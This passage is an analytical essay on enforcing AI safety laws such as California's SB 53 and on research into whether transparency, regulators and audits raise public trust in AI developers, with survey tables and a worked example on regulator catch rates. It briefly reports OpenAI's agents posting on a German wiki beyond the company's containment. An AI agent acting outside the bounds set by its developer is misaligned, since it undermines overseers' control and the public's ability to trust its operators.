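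It would be better for a regulator to set a minimum that every framework has to meet than to leave the standard entirely to the company. Developers could then promise more than the minimum but not less. New York's office might do some of this through its rulemaking power, and the EU's AI Office can say that a signatory's framework falls short of the code. Courts could also interpret ambiguous commitments against the company that drafted them, as they often do with contracts. That would give developers a reason to write clearly, although some would respond by promising very little.

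### Who will enforce the laws?

California sends its incident reports to an agency that mainly prepares for disasters, and New York assigned its law to a department that supervises banks and insurers. Neither is an obvious place for experts on AI agents to work. New York's choice is the better one because its officials have experience examining reluctant companies, and because large developers must pay a share of the new office's running costs, which should give it a steadier budget than an annual appropriation would. However, the office may become sympathetic to the few companies whose fees it depends on, though the fees are mandatory.

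Attorneys general, by contrast, know how to force a company to hand over documents but rely on others for technical knowledge. Florida's complaint lists lawyers from a private firm alongside the state's own. It is harder for an industry to capture prosecutors in many states than a single regulator. Prosecutors are more likely to choose cases that attract attention, such as one about a chatbot's part in a teenager's death, than a dispute about what "in conjunction with" means in a safety framework.

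The clearest sign of industry influence so far is in how the laws were drafted. To meet opponents' objections, California's legislators dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty by 90% and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Some of the other changes were sensible, such as sparing companies with little revenue. The industry was divided, with Anthropic supporting the bill and several technology trade groups still opposing it. But according to the committee's analysis, some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, because the latest amendments had been printed only the week before.

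Some of these problems would be easier to fix if outsiders could see what the enforcers do. In the game models of Alalawi and colleagues, enforcement held up best when users could tell which regulators were lax. Under SB 53, nobody outside the attorney general's office can tell whether it examined the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint and found nothing wrong, or never looked into it. A duty to publish a short, reasoned decision on each substantial complaint would cost little and would not require the state to reveal ongoing investigations.

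## Whether openness or enforcement makes the public trust AI developers

Companies and governments often defend disclosure and regulation by saying they build public trust. According to Computer Weekly, Ginny Badanes of Microsoft told MPs and peers in February 2026 that people would not use a technology they did not trust, and that strong but proportionate regulation would help secure that trust. Researchers can test claims like this, but a measure that increases trust in developers does not necessarily lead people to trust the right ones.

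Suppose half the public trusts each of two developers, one careful and one careless. The table shows two things that might happen next.

| | Trust the careful developer | Trust the careless developer | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| After a publicity campaign by both companies | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0 |
| After an inspector publishes findings on both | 70% | 20% | 45% | 50 points |

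Only the inspections helped people tell the companies apart, but a survey of trust in AI companies in general would make the campaign look like a success and the inspections like a failure. Warranted trust, in O'Neill's sense, depends on how much more people trust the trustworthy companies than the untrustworthy ones, while most research measures something closer to average trust.

### Openness and trust in government

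Much of the research concerns governments, which have been under pressure for decades to publish information about themselves. *25 Years of Transparency Research* (Cucciniello, Porumbescu and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2017) reviewed 187 studies from 1990 to 2015. Of the fifteen that tested whether openness raised trust in government, seven found that it did, three found that it lowered trust, four had mixed results and one found no effect. By contrast, all seven studies of corruption found that openness reduced it.

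The results on accountability were also mixed. Six studies found that openness improved accountability, six found that it did so only in some areas, and four found no relationship. Researchers generally blamed the lack of forums where citizens could act on what they learned, which fits Bovens's view that somebody has to create the forum.

Cucciniello and colleagues noticed that surveys tended to find that openness and trust go together, while experiments and case studies tended to find negative or mixed effects. In a doctoral thesis, Ripamonti attributes some of this difference to common source bias, which arises when the same people supply the data on both openness and trust. Someone who likes the government will probably rate it as both open and trustworthy, even if its openness had nothing to do with their opinion. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who sees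 which information.

A later meta-analysis was somewhat more positive. *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (2022) combined 436 results from 49 studies and found that openness raised trust by a small but statistically significant 0.13 on average. If 0.13 is read as a correlation, openness accounts for less than 2 per cent of the differences in trust between people. The effect was weaker when governments published information online and when the information concerned how they made decisions. Both conditions apply to a developer that explains on its website why it released a model.

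### Experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea

Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues (2013), in *A Cross-National Comparative Experiment on the Effect of Transparency*, ran three experiments with 381 Dutch students and three with 279 Korean students. The Dutch students read web pages about a local government's handling of air pollution, and the Koreans read about national policy on identity theft. Control groups saw no website. Everyone then rated the government body's competence, benevolence and honesty on a five-point scale. The table shows the results for competence.

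| What the students saw | Netherlands | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| A full account of how officials made a decision | No significant change | Down 0.93 |
| The good and bad sides of a policy | No significant change | Down 0.4 |
| Bad results | Lower than among students who saw good results, but not significantly different from the control group | Down 1.06 |
| Good results | No significant change from the control group | No improvement |

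A drop of about one point on a five-point scale is large. None of the experiments significantly changed ratings of honesty or benevolence in either country. A company that publishes its failures to seem honest may not succeed, because students who saw a government do roughly the same did not think it any more honest.

The researchers suggest that Koreans expect more of their government and were therefore more disappointed to learn that it was not all-knowing. They also offer a simpler explanation: the Dutch were more used to open government and critical news coverage. The experiments cannot show which explanation is right, because they differed between countries in topic and level of government as well as in culture. The participants were also students at leading universities, and the Korean groups were small. The finding that openness did little good is better supported than either explanation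 of why it did more harm in Korea.

The Dutch experiment on results also bears on whether trust is well placed. Students who saw bad results rated the government as less competent than students who saw good ones, so the information helped them distinguish good performance from bad. Neither group's rating differed significantly from the control group's, so a study of the average effect of disclosure would have found nothing. The information helped because the researchers chose what each group saw. A government or company that chose for itself would presumably show everyone the good results.

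### Reasons, cues and open meetings

The political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht has studied which kinds of openness persuade people to accept a decision. In *Does transparency generate legitimacy?* (de Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues, 2011), participants read short descriptions of how representatives at a school had made a decision. They were more willing to accept the process if the representatives gave careful reasons afterwards, even when the meeting was closed. Opening the meeting increased acceptance further only if the discussion was respectful and rational.

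Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen found something similar for algorithms in 2023. In an experiment that Aula and Erkkilä cite, explaining an algorithm increased people's trust in the government's use of it more than making it accessible, for example by letting outside experts analyse it.

Publishing reasons and explanations seems to impress the public more than giving access to meetings or algorithms. This is worrying for anyone who wants trust to be justified, because an organisation writes its own explanations and can leave out an embarrassing motive, which an expert with access could discover. A developer that wanted to raise trust with little effort would therefore publish a well-written justification for each release and keep its meeting minutes private.

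*Transparency actually* (de Fine Licht, 2014), an experiment with 1,099 participants, also tested whether people notice how open a process really is. People who thought a political decision was open considered the procedure fairer and were more willing to accept the result. But this perception depended mainly on cues, such as an outside source describing the process as open, and much less on how open it was. Actual openness had no direct effect on whether people accepted the decision.

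If people judge AI developers in the same way, a company could gain more from a reputation for openness than from being open. Few people will compare two system cards, so most must rely on what others tell them. That is less reasonable when a journalist is repeating the company's press release than when someone has checked its claims.

The effect of openness also depends on what is being decided. De Fine Licht's thesis, *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?*, reports five experiments in which openness sometimes made decisions seem less legitimate, most notably decisions about life and death. De Fine Licht (2014) argues in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* that openness works less well when a policy trades lives or well-being against something else. Frontier developers make this kind of decision when they release a model that has some chance of helping a terrorist. Readers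 may think worse of Anthropic for publishing its estimates of certain threats than of a competitor that never mentions those threats.

### The right to ask

The studies above mostly concern information that a government chose to publish. Britain's Freedom of Information Act, which came into force in 2005, gave the public an enforceable right to request information from more than 100,000 public bodies. This is closer to scrutiny because the person asking chooses the question.

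Worthy (2010), in *More open but not more trusted?*, identified six objectives for the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 and assessed its effects on central government. The Act had made government more transparent and, in particular circumstances, more accountable. It had not achieved better decisions, better public understanding, more participation or more trust. Worthy did not blame the Act for this, and thought the objectives had been too ambitious.

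In evidence published on openparliament.ca, a site for Canadian parliamentary records, Worthy gave two reasons for the result on trust. The first is that only a few stories based on the Act reach the press, and those are generally negative. The second is that people who already distrust the government sometimes make requests that confirm their distrust. Press coverage of system cards is probably skewed in the same way, since a newspaper is much more likely to report one alarming test than fifty reassuring ones.

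Telling people about such a right does not seem to help either. *Latent transparency and trust in government* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin, 2020) reports two survey experiments that told people about the American freedom of information law. Learning about the law left their trust in government agencies unchanged or slightly lower, although the researchers had expected it to rise. This is fairly relevant to whether people would trust AI developers more if they knew that a law obliged developers to answer questions. However, the agencies in the experiments were part of the government that wrote the law, whereas an AI regulator would be separate from the companies it regulates.

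An enforceable right can change conduct without changing anyone's opinion. In a field experiment described in REF 2021, the UK's assessment of university research, researchers sent out requests for information, presenting half as requests under the Freedom of Information Act and half as requests outside it. The requests under the Act were significantly more likely to get a reply. Worthy argued in a 2025 article, *Freedom of Information*, that the law had mostly strengthened democracy. A disclosure law for AI could likewise be worth having even if surveys showed no change in trust.

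### Hearing from a regulator

Regulators can also publish their own decisions, as California's attorney general might with complaints under SB 53. Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues (2019), in *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, tested whether this increases trust among a representative sample of 1,546 Dutch adults. Each participant read about one of three agencies, which supervise financial markets, health care and schools. Some read only general information. The others read about the agency's choice between imposing a penalty and showing leniency in an enforcement case, and some of that group also learned how or why the agency made its decision.

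Reading about a decision significantly increased trust in the education and health inspectorates but not in the financial regulator. Giving the agency's reasons had a clearer effect than other kinds of openness only for the education inspectorate. Still, the results are more encouraging than most research on government, and the sample was much better than a group of students.

The researchers point out that people cannot judge the quality of a nursing home or a bank by themselves, so they depend on a regulator having done its job. Users of AI models also rely on others to check for dangers that ordinary use does not reveal. But the experiment measured trust in the regulators, not in the nursing homes, banks and schools they supervise. If an AI regulator explained its decisions, people might trust it more and trust the developers it penalised less, which could be the right result.

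*Does public sector performance information impact stakeholders?*, a meta-analysis of 75 studies, found that information about how well public bodies perform had stronger effects when third parties supplied it. This supports using outside auditors. But good news also had stronger effects than bad, so a favourable report from an outsider is particularly persuasive, which gives a company a reason to hire an auditor likely to write one.

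### What people say about AI

The largest AI survey here, reported in the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), began in November 2024 and covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*.

In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, surveyed 3,513 people with the Alan Turing Institute. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) and Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation* report the main results. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* explains that the fieldwork took place in November 2024 with a randomly selected panel. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* covers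 another poll the Ada Lovelace Institute ran in late 2025.

| Survey | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG, 47 countries | How willing people are to trust AI | 46% willing, 35% unwilling, 19% neither |
| Same | Whether regulation of AI "is needed" | 70% agree |
| Same | Whether current laws and safeguards are adequate (four statements) | 43% agree |
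| Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, UK, 2024 | Whether laws and regulation would increase their comfort with AI | 72% yes, up from 62% in 2023 |
| Same | Whether it is important that government or regulators can halt seriously harmful AI products | Nearly 90% yes |
| Same | Who should oversee AI safety | Over 75% choose government or independent regulators, not companies alone |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, UK, late 2025 | Support for an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers | 89% |

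The public clearly wants enforcement, but the surveys measure trust in different things, not always in developers. The Melbourne researchers define trust as willingness to rely on an AI system's output or share information with it. A person might follow a chatbot's recipe and still doubt that its maker would report a dangerous fault. *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025) reports that 44 per cent of the British public trusted technology companies in the same late-2025 poll.

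People seem to distinguish between kinds of trustworthiness. In the Melbourne survey, 65 per cent thought AI systems were technically capable and provided a helpful service, but only 52 per cent thought they were safe, secure and ethically sound. This is sensible, because users can judge helpfulness for themselves.

The form of a question also affects how much support people express. In the Melbourne survey, 64 per cent agreed that a dedicated, independent regulator should regulate AI, but 65 per cent agreed that the industry should. People could agree with every option, and the two groups must overlap. Those who agreed with both may have wanted both, or just liked the idea of somebody regulating AI. The British question about oversight forced a clearer choice by setting governments and regulators against "private companies alone".

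People gave all these answers before the break-ins of July 2026, while the dangers of AI agents were still mostly hypothetical. Levels of trust may well have changed since.

### Wanting regulation and trusting because of it

The 72 per cent figure is based on respondents' predictions of how they would feel under a law that nobody had described to them, so it doesn't show that regulation would raise trust. Someone imagining a strict regulator and someone imagining a simple labelling rule could both answer yes, but an actual law would disappoint at least one of them.

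Better evidence comes from the Melbourne survey, where people who thought current regulation was adequate were much more likely to trust AI (a correlation of 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match). Trust was less strongly correlated with confidence in organisations to develop and use AI in the public interest, at 0.51. The researchers conclude that effective regulation is important for AI adoption.

The correlation is too strong to ignore, but Ripamonti's point about common sources helps explain a weakness in it. One of the four statements that measured adequacy was that there were enough safeguards "to make me feel comfortable" with the use of AI. Agreeing with this is close to trusting AI, so the two measures were bound to be related. Trust could also come first, since someone who finds a chatbot reliable may assume it is properly regulated.

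Most respondents were also judging rules they knew little about. Only 17 per cent were aware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country, but 43 per cent thought the protections adequate. So at least a quarter of all respondents thought the protections adequate without knowing of any rule. Some may have had companies' own safeguards or ordinary consumer law in mind. But the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that people learn about a law, judge it to be good and then trust AI more.

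The differences between countries suggest the same thing. In India, 73 per cent considered current protections adequate, more than 60 per cent were willing to trust AI, and only 48 per cent thought regulation was needed. In Finland, 23 per cent considered protections adequate, about a quarter were willing to trust AI, and 86 per cent wanted regulation. Yet Finland was subject to the EU's AI Act, which was much stricter than anything in India, although most of its duties had not yet taken effect. In these two countries, demand for regulation seems to reflect distrust of AI more than a willingness to trust it once it is regulated.

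Regulation may still raise trust, for example by preventing accidents that would have made people suspicious, even if those people have never heard of the law. That effect would take years to appear and would be hard to separate from the effects of other changes. People may also want a regulator because it would protect them, in which case their support is a good reason to create one even if they never become more trusting.

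### When less trust is an improvement

If disclosure reveals a real fault, people should trust the company less in that respect. In September 2026, for example, people read that OpenAI's agents had posted on a German wiki. Those who then had less confidence in the company's ability to contain its agents were better informed than before. Their lower trust is not evidence against disclosure, because their earlier trust depended on not knowing about the fault.

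Transparency seems to reduce trust in some governments. In *Seeing the State*, Bauhr, Grimes and Harring (2010) compared countries with different levels of corruption and found that greater transparency reduced political trust but increased civic engagement where corruption was relatively high. They suggest that the discontent may lead to more accountability and better government. The Living Library's *Does transparency lead to trust?* similarly argues that it is sometimes better for citizens not to trust their government.

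The public can still lose too much trust in a company, or lose trust in the wrong one. The Dutch and Korean experiments found that bad news had more effect than good news, so a developer that reports its problems may lose more trust than it should. A developer that stays silent may keep its reputation, since participants in Jin, Luca and Martin's experiments were too generous towards people who reported nothing.

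To judge whether a fall in trust is warranted, researchers need to know how the companies behaved. Voluntary reports rarely show this, because each company decides how hard to look for problems and which ones to count. Such reports are therefore likely to lower trust first in the most candid companies, rather than in those that behaved worst. Compulsory reporting under common rules would be fairer, even if average trust fell further.

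### Unearned confidence in a visible regulator

The opposite danger is that people will trust developers more because a regulator exists, even if it does very little. De Fine Licht's finding about cues makes this plausible, since participants relied more on an outsider's description of a process than on the process itself. Official approval is a strong cue, and most people cannot find out what the regulator checked.

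How much confidence an approval deserves depends on how many unsafe models the regulator catches:

chance that an approved model is safe = safe models ÷ (safe models + unsafe models the regulator missed)

Suppose that 80 out of 100 models are safe and the regulator approves all of them. A good regulator that catches 18 of the 20 unsafe models approves 82 models, about 98 per cent of which are safe. A weak regulator that catches only 2 approves 98 models, about 82 per cent of which are safe. Without any regulator the figure would be 80 per cent, so the weak regulator's approval justifies hardly any extra confidence. If the public were 95 per cent confident in a model approved by either regulator, it would be a little too cautious about the good regulator's approvals and far too confident in the weak one's.

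This calculation slightly understates the value of weak regulators because it ignores deterrence. Some developers would make their models safer before submitting them, which would justify some of the confidence. But a developer that knew how little the regulator caught would have less reason to do so.

Too much trust can also cause harm by itself, because people who trust a product check it less. A hospital that would have tested a model might skip the test after seeing an official seal, removing one of the few independent checks on the developer. In the game models of Bashir and colleagues, safety similarly declined when users checked less often.

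A mild version of this could already happen in Britain. AISI tests models but does not approve them, and people could easily mistake government testing for government approval. A developer could truthfully mention AISI's testing in its publicity and benefit from the mistake.

Regulators could reduce the problem by publishing what they examined, what they could not examine and how often they refused approval. They could also occasionally give their own testers a model with a planted fault and publish whether the testers found it. Outsiders could then roughly estimate the catch rate in the formula above. A regulator with a poor catch rate would have an incentive to avoid such tests, so a parliamentary committee or audit office would probably have to require them.

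An experiment could directly test whether people trust the developers that deserve it. Participants would rate several fictional AI developers, some careful and some careless, after seeing either the company's own safety report, an independent audit, a regulator's seal or a record of past penalties. The audits and penalties would have to reflect each company's real conduct most of the time but not always, as they do in life. For each kind of evidence, researchers would then compare both the average level of trust and the gap in trust between careful and careless companies. A seal that raised trust in all the companies equally would raise the average without helping participants tell careful companies from careless ones.
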